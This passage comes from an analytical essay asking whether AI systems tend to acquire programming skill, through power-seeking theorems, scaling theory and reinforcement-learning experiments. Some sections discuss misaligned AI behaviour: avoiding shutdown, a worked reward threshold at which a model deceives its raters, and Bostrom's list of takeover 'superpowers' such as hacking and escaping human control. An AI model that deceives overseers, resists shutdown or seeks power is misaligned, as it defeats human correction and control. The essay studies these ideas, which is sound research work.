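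Thorstad also questions what should count as a separate outcome. Suppose an agent's designers could send it to "Dreamland" instead of shutting it down. Dreamland is a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, and in each state it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Taken at face value, this gives designers an easy way to keep agents from doing harm. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. The number of states would then be a poor guide to what the agent will do, but the argument that it will avoid shutdown relies on that number.

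The programming example has the same weakness. If B, C and D were always worth exactly the same to the agent, they would amount to a single option. The probability that learning is best would then fall from 0.75d to 0.5d, and the bias towards learning would disappear. Many agents probably would care which program they got, since programs can do very different things, such as check a proof, forecast the weather or run a factory. But the theorems assume this about programming rather than prove it.

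### How strong is the bias?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's goals are random, and finds that very little follows about which acts it will prefer. The value the agent places on each possible world is an independent draw from a symmetric distribution, with the same average for every world. In any one-off choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them is to improve its own mind or develop a new technology.

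When Sia has three or more acts to choose from and its values are normally distributed, it is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The bias can be slight. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances of choosing three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%. The bias may also make Sia less likely to choose cognitive enhancement, because Sia can't know what it would choose once it had become cleverer.

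Unlike most of Thorstad's objections, this one is directly about abilities. But Gallow gets even odds by fixing the consequences of each act before drawing Sia's values. The consequences of learning a skill depend on those values, because Sia will use the skill for its own purposes. Sia may not know in advance which program it will write, but it can expect to write one that serves its goals.

Gallow allows for this when analysing sequences of choices, and the answer changes. In a game called "Take or Wait?", Sia is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. Sia will probably wait on the first day, because it would take the first prize only if it preferred that prize to all the later ones. Learning to program before choosing among B, C and D has the same structure. Gallow therefore agrees that random goals favour acts that lead to more choices, and gaining some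 abilities would be such an act.

Gallow still thinks this is a weak basis for prediction. If you ask people to pick a number up to a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either. Similarly, an agent could be more likely to learn programming than any other skill without being likely to learn it. In a reply to readers of a draft, Gallow adds that acts that lead to more choices also tend to be less predictable. The two biases then work against each other, and Gallow doesn't know which is stronger.

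The thesis is true but uninformative if we ignore the resources needed to acquire an ability. Gallow points out that an ability can't leave an agent worse off if acquiring it takes no resources, but this is as true of dancing the Macarena as of programming. To single out programming, one has to show that, unlike dancing, it is worth learning for many goals despite the resources required.

### When the theorems allow predictions

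The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks the critics have gone too far. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) admits that the basic results are elementary but argues that they are informative because they also show when an agent would give something up to gain power. Tarsney compares situations by the lotteries they offer, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. Tarsney also treats the agent's goals as random, but makes fewer assumptions about them than Gallow does. The assumptions are that no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, that no set of goals is ruled out in advance, and that the agent is not indifferent between everything.

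If one situation offers every lottery that another does, and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the first situation extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will accept a small enough risk to reach it. If one range includes the other only after some outcomes are relabelled, the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger range, but not necessarily more likely.

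Free information fits this scheme well, since an agent can always ignore it. Tarsney includes cognitive improvements that help an agent get more out of its existing evidence. Free programming lessons would fit too, provided the agent kept all its old options. In the example with outcomes A to D, however, the agent gives up A to learn, so the theorem about relabelled outcomes guarantees only that learning is at least as likely as taking A. The 75% figure depends on the extra assumption that the utilities are independent and uniform.

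Most real choices involve giving something up, and Tarsney expects the results to predict behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. With that power, an agent could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, which would put it in a better position than almost any other, whatever it wanted. The results may predict little in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for that much power. This limit applies to programming, which on its own falls far short of absolute power. But an agent gives up much less by reading a manual than by trying to seize power, so picking up an easy skill may come closer to Tarsney's ideal case of gaining options without losing any.

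The results are least helpful for comparing one ability with another. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict which of the two a random agent would choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets an equal chance of the other three. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

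An agent that values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 prefers the first situation, which gives it an expected value of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 prefers the second, which gives it an expected value of 1/2 rather than 1/3. Which situation gives more power therefore depends on how easily the agent is satisfied.

Skills can differ in the same way. Careful testing mostly prevents bad results, so agents that are easy to satisfy would have more reason to learn it. Skill at invention makes a rare good result more likely, so agents that are hard to satisfy would have more reason to learn that. Anyone who predicts that agents will learn programming in particular therefore needs to explain what it does for them that other skills don't.

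## Which abilities do the theories predict, and is coding among them?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. They are more specific than the instrumental values in the 2012 paper, so it is easier to see where programming would help. The purposes in the table below come from *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post that summarises the chapter. The last column applies the list to programming.

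| Superpower | What it is for | Role of programming |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving the AI's own intelligence | Large, since much of the work is writing and testing software |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition | Small, though simulations can help to compare plans |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, gaining support, influencing what people do | Small, though software can run many conversations at once |
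| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control | Essential |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Large, for design and simulation |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on the takeover | Varies, since software is one of many things to sell |

Programming is not on the list, but an agent that wanted several of these powers would have several reasons to learn it. The time spent learning would then pay off across more tasks. Bostrom also points out that an AI with a few narrow skills could use them to produce others. For example, an AI that was good at AI research might build its own social skills. Programming may be unusual in this respect, because a software agent could use it to work on almost any of its other abilities. (A very persuasive agent has an alternative, which is to talk people into doing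 the work.)

However, Bostrom chose these skills because they would be useful in a takeover, and an agent that sorts invoices needs none of them. He also counts an AI as having a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI could program better than any person and still not qualify.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, noticed that some superpowers closely match Bostrom's instrumental values. Intelligence amplification corresponds to cognitive enhancement, and technology research to technological perfection, so the general argument for convergence covers these two fairly directly. Others have extended the argument. For example, *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) uses Omohundro's reasoning to argue that advanced systems would be motivated to develop social manipulation. The same reasoning would cover almost any skill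 that helps in dealing with people, so we can't use it to predict which skills will appear first.

Benthall also doubts that an agent could gain much by rewriting itself. Prediction is central to intelligence, and an agent can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. New software can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster until they reach the limits of the hardware. The agent can't intelligently choose better starting assumptions, because those are what it believes before it has any evidence. Data has no such limit, but the agent has to collect it from the outside world.

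If Benthall is right, an agent would eventually gain more from using programming to gather data than from using it to redesign itself. But Benthall doesn't show that today's systems are near that point, and an agent could improve greatly before reaching it.

### Abilities that lower the loss

Training can also produce abilities in a system that has no goal of acquiring them. In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt proposed two principles for predicting which abilities will emerge.

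The first uses the training loss, which measures how badly a model does on its training task. Larger models trained on more data reliably reach a lower loss, so an ability that would lower the loss but that current models lack is a good candidate to emerge in later ones. Arithmetic fits this pattern, because some of the text models learn to predict contains sums.

Programming fits the principle too, since understanding what a program does makes its next line easier to predict. But this is direct training on code, and if developers removed all code from the training data, the principle would give much less reason to expect the model to program well.

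Planning is a better example of an ability that could arise indirectly. It helps a model predict what characters in a story will do, and it helps with other text too because, as Steinhardt points out, people usually write with a plan in mind.

Steinhardt's second principle is that complex heuristics replace simple ones as models grow. His main example is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. This improved the performance of large models but worsened that of small ones, apparently because small models made mistakes in the steps that led to wrong answers.

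Something similar could happen with code. A small model might complete a loop by copying the most common continuation, which works well on familiar programs. A larger one might track what each variable contains, which takes more steps but also works on new programs.

Steinhardt adds that an ability may not emerge even if it would lower the loss, because the loss could stop falling or other abilities could lower it just as well.

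### Why an ability can stay unused

A model may already have an ability but not use it, because a simpler method still earns more reward. Steinhardt's example is deception, defined as misleading the supervisor instead of doing the task because this earns at least as much reward. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

Suppose people rate a model's answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer that nobody detects gets 6.5, and a deceptive answer that someone catches gets 1. If deception goes undetected with probability p, it earns more on average when

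6.5p + 1 × (1 − p) > 6,

which means p > 10/11, or about 91%. At 90% the deceptive answer averages 5.95, and at 92% it averages 6.06. A small improvement in skill could therefore take the model from never deceiving to always deceiving. Steinhardt expects the real change to be more gradual, because some questions are easier to deceive people about than others.

The threshold depends heavily on the penalty. If a detected deception received 5 instead of 1, deception would be the better choice at success rates above about 67%.

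The same calculation applies to harmless abilities. Suppose a mathematics system is rewarded only for correct answers and solves 70% of its problems when it reasons in words. Training will favour writing programs instead once they give the right answer more than 70% of the time. On problems that need an enormous search, reasoning in words might succeed only 5% of the time, so writing programs would be worthwhile even if they worked only 10% of the time.

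Reinforcement learning can't strengthen an ability that the system never uses, so its ability to program has to get close to the threshold in some other way, such as through pre-training. Someone who watched the system solve ordinary problems at the 60% stage might conclude that it couldn't program at all.

### How often is a skill useful?

So far, "useful for many tasks" has been rather vague. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a way to make it precise. They assume that knowledge and skills come in separate pieces, called quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not learned. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others because they help with more of the data, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Their last assumption is that the kth most useful quantum helps with a share of the data

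p_k ∝ k^−(α+1),

where α is a positive number. If every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it helps, then after a model has learned n quanta, the loss it could still remove is roughly proportional to n^−α.

Michaud and colleagues also suppose that a network needs a minimum number of relevant examples, τ, to learn a quantum. About D × p_k of the D training examples use quantum k, so the network learns that quantum only if D × p_k is at least τ.

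Suppose a network needs 1,000 relevant examples to learn a skill. It would then need about a million passages to learn a skill that helps with one passage in 1,000, and about 100 billion to learn one obscure chess opening that helps with one passage in 100 million.

A small drop in loss can accompany a large number of new skills. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 for one family of language models. At that value, their model implies that ten times as much data would let a network learn about 8.4 times as many quanta, while its reducible loss would fall by only about 16%.

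"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested its theory on 500 artificial tasks. In each one, a network received a string of 100 random bits and had to classify the number of 1s among three particular bits as odd or even. Some tasks came up much more often than others. With more data or larger networks, the networks learned more tasks, roughly from the most common to the rarest. They learned each task quite suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly because the jumps came at different times.

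Programming consists of many quanta, such as closing brackets, remembering what a variable contains, and fixing a loop that runs one time too many. A model should learn the common ones early and some of the rare ones long after people consider it a good programmer. Many also help outside programming. Following nested conditions helps with reading contracts, for example, so a network can also learn it from text that contains no code. By contrast, knowing the fourth move of an obscure opening helps with little besides games that use it.

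Frequency isn't the only thing that matters, though. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add difficulty to the model. The time a network takes to learn a skill is roughly proportional to

difficulty given what it already knows / share of examples that need the skill.

Their example is a network learning to calculate x⁸. This may be very hard to learn directly, but it is much easier for a network that can already square numbers, since it only has to square three times. Similarly, suppose fixing loops is ten times rarer than some unrelated skill, but thirty times easier for a model that already understands loops. The model should learn to fix loops first. This favours skills built from common parts, as most programming skills probably are.

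But networks don't always learn the reusable part first. Minniti and colleagues varied how often simple tasks, and composite tasks built on them, appeared in a network's training data. The network learned the simple tasks first when both kinds were about equally common, but when the composite tasks were five times as common, it learned most of those first, apparently by a more direct route. A model could likewise learn a narrow trick for a common kind of program without learning the general skill behind it.

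The assumption that skills come in separate pieces may also be wrong. In real language models, predictions of most words improved at several model sizes rather than in a single jump. Michaud and colleagues suggest that several quanta help with each word, but accept that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls as training continues. The prediction that models learn common skills before equally difficult rare ones doesn't depend much on these details.

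### Is convergence what makes general intelligence possible?

Broad skills can exist only because different tasks have parts in common. *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible* (tailcalled, 2022) argues that instrumental convergence arises for the same reason. Many plans involve getting money because they include a step that costs money, just as many problems include a step that arithmetic can solve.

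The argument starts from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every method does equally well on average across all conceivable tasks. Those tasks include arithmetic tests that deduct a point for each correct answer. In real life, correct arithmetic helps far more often than it hurts, so arithmetic is worth learning. If tasks had nothing in common, each would need its own method, and there would be no general intelligence.

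On this view, algorithms can be instrumentally convergent too. tailcalled gives the example of multiplying large matrices, a calculation that many AI systems rely on. One forum member objected that instrumental convergence concerns what agents want, and tailcalled agreed that people usually use the term for goals.

If a method is useful for many tasks, we should expect training and human researchers to keep finding it. But a system that has the method won't necessarily try to acquire more such methods, just as a pocket calculator contains some very widely useful algorithms but has no goals.

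Another reader, Logan Zoellner, argued that intelligence really comes from simplicity. Playing Go and factoring large numbers have no sub-goals in common, but a system that tries simple hypotheses first would still do better at both than one that tries every possible algorithm. tailcalled replied that people use very different algorithms for the two problems, as the theory predicts, and that the main thing the problems share is a need for computing power.

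The two tasks are otherwise unrelated, but a program can do either one, so an agent that can write and run code has one skill that helps with both. This is a good reason to think programming is unusually convergent, but only for systems that can run the programs they write.

### Would training find the ability?

The predictions about training assume that if an ability would lower the loss, training will probably produce it. Alex Turner, whose work on power-seeking theorems was discussed earlier, objected to this assumption in a forum discussion about deceptive AI. Turner thinks people too often describe two algorithms in English, decide that one would get a lower loss, and conclude that training will produce that one. Training makes small, loss-reducing changes to the current model rather than comparing finished algorithms, and these changes may never lead to the better algorithm.

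Turner's evidence includes distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The small network can reach a substantially lower loss this way than by training on the original data until it stops improving. So a better solution was available to a network of that size, but ordinary training did not reach it.

Turner's opponent in the discussion replied that training clearly favours models that perform well, so we can take good performance as given and ask which way of achieving it is easiest for training to find. Turner answered that we don't understand training well enough to know that it makes this kind of trade-off.

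In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) give an example of training failing to find a good solution. They trained 40 small networks to say whether the number of 1s among 16 particular bits was odd or even. None learned the task within two billion examples. They then trained 40 networks on a mixture of the same task and four easier ones, each using only four of the 16 bits. This time 27 learned the full task, most of them within about 200 million examples. The solution to the full task was equally good in both cases, but training found it only when the networks also had easier tasks to learn.

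The researchers describe the task as fairly contrived and note that developers can train many useful systems on narrow data alone. Still, their work suggests that Turner's objection should matter least for abilities with plenty of easier versions to learn from. Programming is one of these, because people have published everything from one-line examples to entire operating systems. The objection is more serious for an ability such as sophisticated deception, where clumsy early attempts may only lower the reward.

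The same researchers also looked for the parts of a language model that handle Python. They removed parts of the model and then briefly retrained it on Python files. Removing random parts worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so they found no separate set of "Python" neurons. This could be because programming relies on parts of the model that it also uses for other things, or because the model spreads every skill over many neurons.

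### How the forecasts turned out

In *What will GPT 2030 look like*, from 2023, Steinhardt also predicted that language models in 2030 would be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics, and better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems. At the time, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AI to score 80% on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, in 2027 and to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2028.

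Progress was faster than that. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* reports that in October 2026, AI solved hundreds of the most important problems in mathematics, many of them open for decades. AI had also found software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades, and had run elaborate hacking operations against real companies. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that by mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored about 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, a demanding test of software engineering.

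Many experts expected AI to take longer to learn programming than it did. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, reported two sets of estimates, one giving AI an even chance of writing Python code by about 2028 and the other by about 2031. GPT-4 was already beating a strong human baseline on a set of programming puzzles in 2023.

Some later forecasts were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted that coding agents would score 85% on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports top scores of 80% in August and 82% at the end of September. The forecasters later judged that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as they had predicted, according to *Q2 5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue*.

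Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reports that a January 2026 forecast of the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate already looked too low by early March.

Forecasts also depend on what counts as success. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* defines a "superhuman coder" strictly, as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. During 2025, three of the scenario's authors moved their expected dates for such a system later, and in the first months of 2026 two of them moved theirs earlier.

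None of this is strong evidence that AI systems sought to become better programmers. Steinhardt's forecast was based on scaling laws, the supply of data and computing power, and how quickly scores were rising on particular benchmarks. It also relied on automatic feedback, since a computer can check a proof, and a model can practise hacking on open-source software and see whether an attack works. 80,000 Hours likewise credits reinforcement learning with turning models that could hardly multiply two numbers into ones that could win coding competitions by early 2025.

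Convergence played a smaller part in Steinhardt's forecast. He expected hacking to improve along with general coding ability, which assumes that the two have a lot in common, but this is convergence of methods rather than goals.

Steinhardt's prediction about physical skills helps separate the two explanations. Steinhardt expected these skills to develop more slowly because physical data is expensive to collect, and gave only a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a scale-replica Ferrari on its own. Cheap data and quick feedback give a reason to expect programming first, but usefulness alone does not, because an agent with almost any goal would find both programming and physical skills useful.

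Instrumental convergence may have mattered more among people than in AI systems. Programming is useful for so many human goals that people wrote an enormous amount of code and put much of it online, where AI developers could collect it.

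## Has coding improved in models that were not being trained to code?

In several experiments, models scored much higher on programming tests after further training on only mathematics or only conversation. But these models had almost certainly been trained on a lot of code before the experiments began, and a model trained on almost no code can barely program. The experiments are therefore better evidence that training can strengthen an existing skill than that it can create a new one.

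In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. Hiders earned points for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, but neither earned points for using the boxes and ramps in the arena. Over millions of games, the hiders still learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away first. The agents started untrained, so these skills can't have come from earlier training.

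OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, could write simple Python functions from a description, although its developers hadn't trained it for that purpose. Its training text included web pages with code on them. The skill was slight, and GPT-3 solved none of the 164 short tasks in HumanEval, a programming test that OpenAI published in 2021. Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python, solved 28.8% of them at the first attempt, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming.

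### Programs as a means to right answers

The clearest case of reinforcement as a means comes from *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025). Its authors took base models from the Qwen2.5 family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained them on mathematics problems with known answers. The models could run Python programs while they worked, but the researchers gave them no worked examples of doing so. They call this method ZeroTIR. Each attempt at a problem goes like this:

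1. The model writes until it either gives a final answer, which ends the attempt, or opens a block of Python code.
2. If it has opened a block, it writes a program and closes the block.
3. A separate server runs the program.
4. The system adds the program's output to the text, and the model continues from there as in step 1.

In the early experiments, a model could run up to 20 programs per problem, and the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. The researchers left the server's output out of the training signal because the model hadn't written it.

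Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at one problem. Eight include a program, and six of those reach the right answer. The other eight use only words, and two of those are right. A widely used training method called GRPO gives each attempt the score

A_i = (S_i − mean(S)) / std(S),

where S_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 attempts. Here both equal 0.5, so each right attempt scores +1 and each wrong one −1. The attempts with programs total +4 and the attempts without them total −4, so training makes the model more likely to write programs. (ZeroTIR used two related methods, but they also favour whatever leads to reward.) The program itself earns nothing, so it counts only through the answer it helps to produce.

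Code use fell at the start of training and then rose well above its initial level. The researchers suggest that the early programs were too poor to earn much reward. This fits the threshold from the previous section, since training should favour programs only once they succeed more often than reasoning in words. By the end, the 7-billion-parameter model used code in 89% of its responses. Over 90% of the correct responses that used code ran only one program.

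This model averaged 52.3% on three mathematics benchmarks, against 39.1% for SimpleRL-Zero, a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning without tools. Two of the benchmarks are the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a hard American school competition with 30 problems a year. The ZeroTIR model solved 15 problems from 2024 and 8 from 2025, while SimpleRL-Zero solved 10 and 2. Those 11 extra problems account for most of the 13-point lead, since the gap on the third benchmark, a set of 500 mostly easier problems called MATH-500, was only three points.

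A better-matched comparison holds the training problems and the learning algorithm fixed. Across seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 31.0% when trained with Python and 18.9% when trained without it. A model trained without Python but allowed to use it during testing averaged 22.7% and rarely ran code. So most of the gain depended on practising with the tool rather than just having access to it. The gain came from the competition benchmarks, and on MATH-500 the model trained with Python did slightly worse (80.2% against 82.2%).

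The advantage was smaller in models with 32 billion parameters. The model without tools averaged 35.9%, and the versions with Python ranged from 34.2% to 39.3%, depending on the settings. Perhaps the larger model could already do in words much of what the smaller one needed a program to do.

None of the benchmarks tested programming itself. The model wrote programs more often and got more answers right with them, but it may just have learned when to use a skill it already had. A programming test before and after training would have helped show whether the skill itself improved.

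One reason for caution about the rise in code use is that it can also happen when rewards are random. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of the model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, it wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers with Python to about 90% or more, even when the researchers gave rewards at random.

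When rewards are random, the usefulness of code can't explain why the model wrote more of it. Usefulness probably did matter in ZeroTIR, which started from the general version of Qwen2.5 rather than the mathematics version, and whose programs actually ran. Training a model with access to Python but random rewards would show how much it mattered.

### Better programs from training without code

Unlike in ZeroTIR, code couldn't help to earn the reward in *AceReason-Nemotron*, because its mathematics stage rewarded only the final answer and gave the model no way to run programs. The two starting models had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Training on about 49,000 mathematics problems raised their scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition programming problems, from 37.6% to 44.4% for the smaller model and from 53.1% to 58.9% for the larger one.

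A second stage of training on 8,520 coding problems raised the models' coding scores to 51.8% and 61.1%. The mathematics training therefore accounts for almost half of the smaller model's total gain in coding and about 70% of the larger one's. Some of this may be due to the order of the stages, because whichever comes first can produce the easy improvements, such as learning to check an answer before giving it.

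Coding improved on every topic the researchers looked at, but most on mathematical ones such as counting and combinatorics. The researchers suggest that these problems draw on mathematical concepts and general reasoning. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) also found that mathematics training improved coding, but its comparison of individual problems didn't support the idea that shared subject matter was the main reason.

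A simpler possibility is that almost any reinforcement learning would have helped. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by training the same base model on different kinds of prompt, using 5,000 prompts and the same learning algorithm in each run. Some runs rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Others used ordinary conversation, and a reward model (a separate model trained on human preferences) scored the replies.

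| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 44.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 82.9% | 61.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on conversation | 82.3% | 56.4% |
| Imitating mathematics solutions | 62.2% | 49.6% |
| Imitating conversations | 64.6% | 51.9% |

MBPP is another set of short Python problems. The mathematics prompts contained almost no programming, but training on them raised the model's HumanEval score by 24 points. Conversation prompts helped about as much, and with only 1,000 of them the model reached 83.5%.

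A model is unlikely to have learned this much programming from 1,000 conversations, and the results for a larger model in the same family add to the doubt. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 32.9% on HumanEval, compared with 58.5% for the smaller model. It scored 87.2% after training on mathematics and 90.2% after training on conversation. The larger model probably didn't know less Python than the smaller one at the start. More likely, it knew how to solve many of these problems but often failed to give a usable solution when asked.

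Yin and colleagues checked whether the model had only learned to format its answers properly. Formatting explained little of the improvement in mathematics, because formatting errors had initially affected only 1.8% of problems, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%. They don't report the same breakdown for code, where formatting may have mattered more.

Imitation helped coding much less than reinforcement learning did, and it may even do harm. *AceReason-Nemotron* mentions a model of the larger size that other developers had fine-tuned on mathematics solutions alone, which scored just 19.3% on LiveCodeBench. But that model had a different training history, so the comparison isn't controlled, and the imitation runs in the table raised coding scores slightly. A plausible reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, which changes the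 model less than copying someone else's solutions does.

How much a skill benefits from training on other subjects also depends on the skill. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on several subjects and found that its MATH-500 score rose by about 20 points whichever subject was used. Its performance on logic and puzzles hardly improved without direct training on them. One guess is that its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and relatively few puzzles, so there was more mathematical skill for any training to bring out. General usefulness explains the result less well, because logic is also useful and would be expected to benefit from almost any training.

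Training on code can also improve other abilities. In 2024, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere compared models pre-trained with and without code, and found that code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% in relative terms. Later results from reinforcement learning are mixed. In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, training on code alone raised scores on AIME, a mathematics exam. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, the effect depended on the starting model. A base model trained on code adopted the rigid format of the exercises so strongly that the researchers sometimes couldn't extract its answers to other questions. Its scores on those questions would then understate what it could do.

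### Did the training add an ability or draw it out?

Many researchers think RLVR mainly makes a model reliable at things it could already do now and then. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves a certain problem 1% of the time and RLVR raises this to 60%. A user who asks once will see a large improvement. But given 256 attempts, the base model would have solved the problem at least once 92% of the time, so it could already find the solution. If its success rate were 0%, more attempts would not have helped.

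In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues used this test to argue that RLVR doesn't take models beyond what their base models can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises them as finding that current RLVR "often remains bounded by the base model". One reason to expect this is that RLVR has nothing to strengthen if no attempt succeeds.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) accepts that this argument has force but draws a different conclusion. A model can practise short steps on problems it sometimes solves, then combine them on problems it could never solve before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts give it only about a 1 in 4,000 chance. If training raises its reliability on each step to 90%, it will solve the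 problem 12% of the time.

Before training, this model could do every step but couldn't solve the problem, and now it can. Much of the dispute is about whether to call this a new ability or to say that training only drew out what was already there. For someone worried about what a system might do, it is usually more important that the model can now solve the problem.

Some experiments do find that models learn to solve problems they previously could not. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that a fair number became solvable during training. Training only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256, while training on easier ones could lower it. With a standard mixture, losses on other problems might therefore hide real gains on hard ones, as the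 model settles on fewer ways of answering.

*AceReason-Nemotron* has similar evidence for code. After both training stages, the smaller model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the starting model on one version of LiveCodeBench, whether it had one attempt or 1,024. On two versions of the test, it solved 30 and 23 problems that the starting model had failed in 64 attempts. But the second stage trained coding directly, so these figures don't show that training on mathematics alone added any new coding ability.

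Researchers have also studied models' internals, again with mixed results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes which answers a model gives but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that models learn to match each type of problem to a strategy already present in the pre-training data. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features related to reasoning that were inactive early in training and clearly active by the end. These findings are compatible, because a model could reuse most of what it already has and still develop a few new features.

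### What random rewards reveal

If a model improves when its rewards carry no information, the rewards can't have taught it the answers. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. With random or wrong-answer rewards, models from two other families, Meta's Llama and the open-source OLMo, mostly improved little or got worse.

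*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three competing explanations, one of which is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark the model can't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

A later version of *Spurious Rewards* supports the second explanation, a quirk of the learning algorithm. The algorithm, GRPO, limits how far a single update can raise the probability of a piece of text. If the limit is 20%, a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but a probability of 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. The limit therefore holds back rare behaviour more than common behaviour, so training can amplify what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes writing Python.

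The third explanation is that strong models improve because most of their attempts are right anyway, so random rewards do them less harm. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by giving two versions of an OLMo model the same attempts and the same random rewards. The later version still gained more on average, so something about the model besides the quality of its attempts must matter. They also saw gains on newly generated problems, which the models can't have memorised.

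Mao and colleagues' main experiment is the most useful for deciding where an ability comes from. They applied reinforcement learning to copies of OLMo-2 that its developers had saved throughout its training. On simple arithmetic problems, an early copy, trained on 34 billion tokens, gained an average of 0.4 points from rewards for correct answers. A copy from the end of pre-training, trained on 3.9 trillion tokens, started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points. After a little "mid-training" on a more carefully chosen mixture of text, even random rewards produced an average gain of 26.8 points. The effect of random rewards was erratic, however. Four of the eight runs accounted for most of that gain, and at some later points random rewards made the model worse.

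For Python problems, neither correct nor random rewards produced much improvement until mid-training. Pre-training, on text mostly from the web, hadn't prepared the model to learn from rewards for working programs. So even direct rewards for programming can fail if a model is poorly prepared, and indirect rewards, such as those for mathematics answers, are unlikely to do better.

A low score is also a poor indicator of how easily a model could gain an ability. Two copies of the model both scored 3.5% on arithmetic, but after the same training one reached 8.5% and the other 55%.

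Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the question of whether RLVR adds abilities is badly posed, because the answer depends on what the base model can already do. In experiments with three small models, some could reliably carry out every step of a task but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never combined the steps correctly. After a modest number of worked examples showed them how to do so, the same training produced large gains.

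ZeroTIR probably worked because its base models could already write programs that were sometimes right, so the reward could strengthen that ability. Usefulness can help explain which of a model's existing skills improve, but the model has to acquire the basics of those skills some other way.

### Models that have read almost no code

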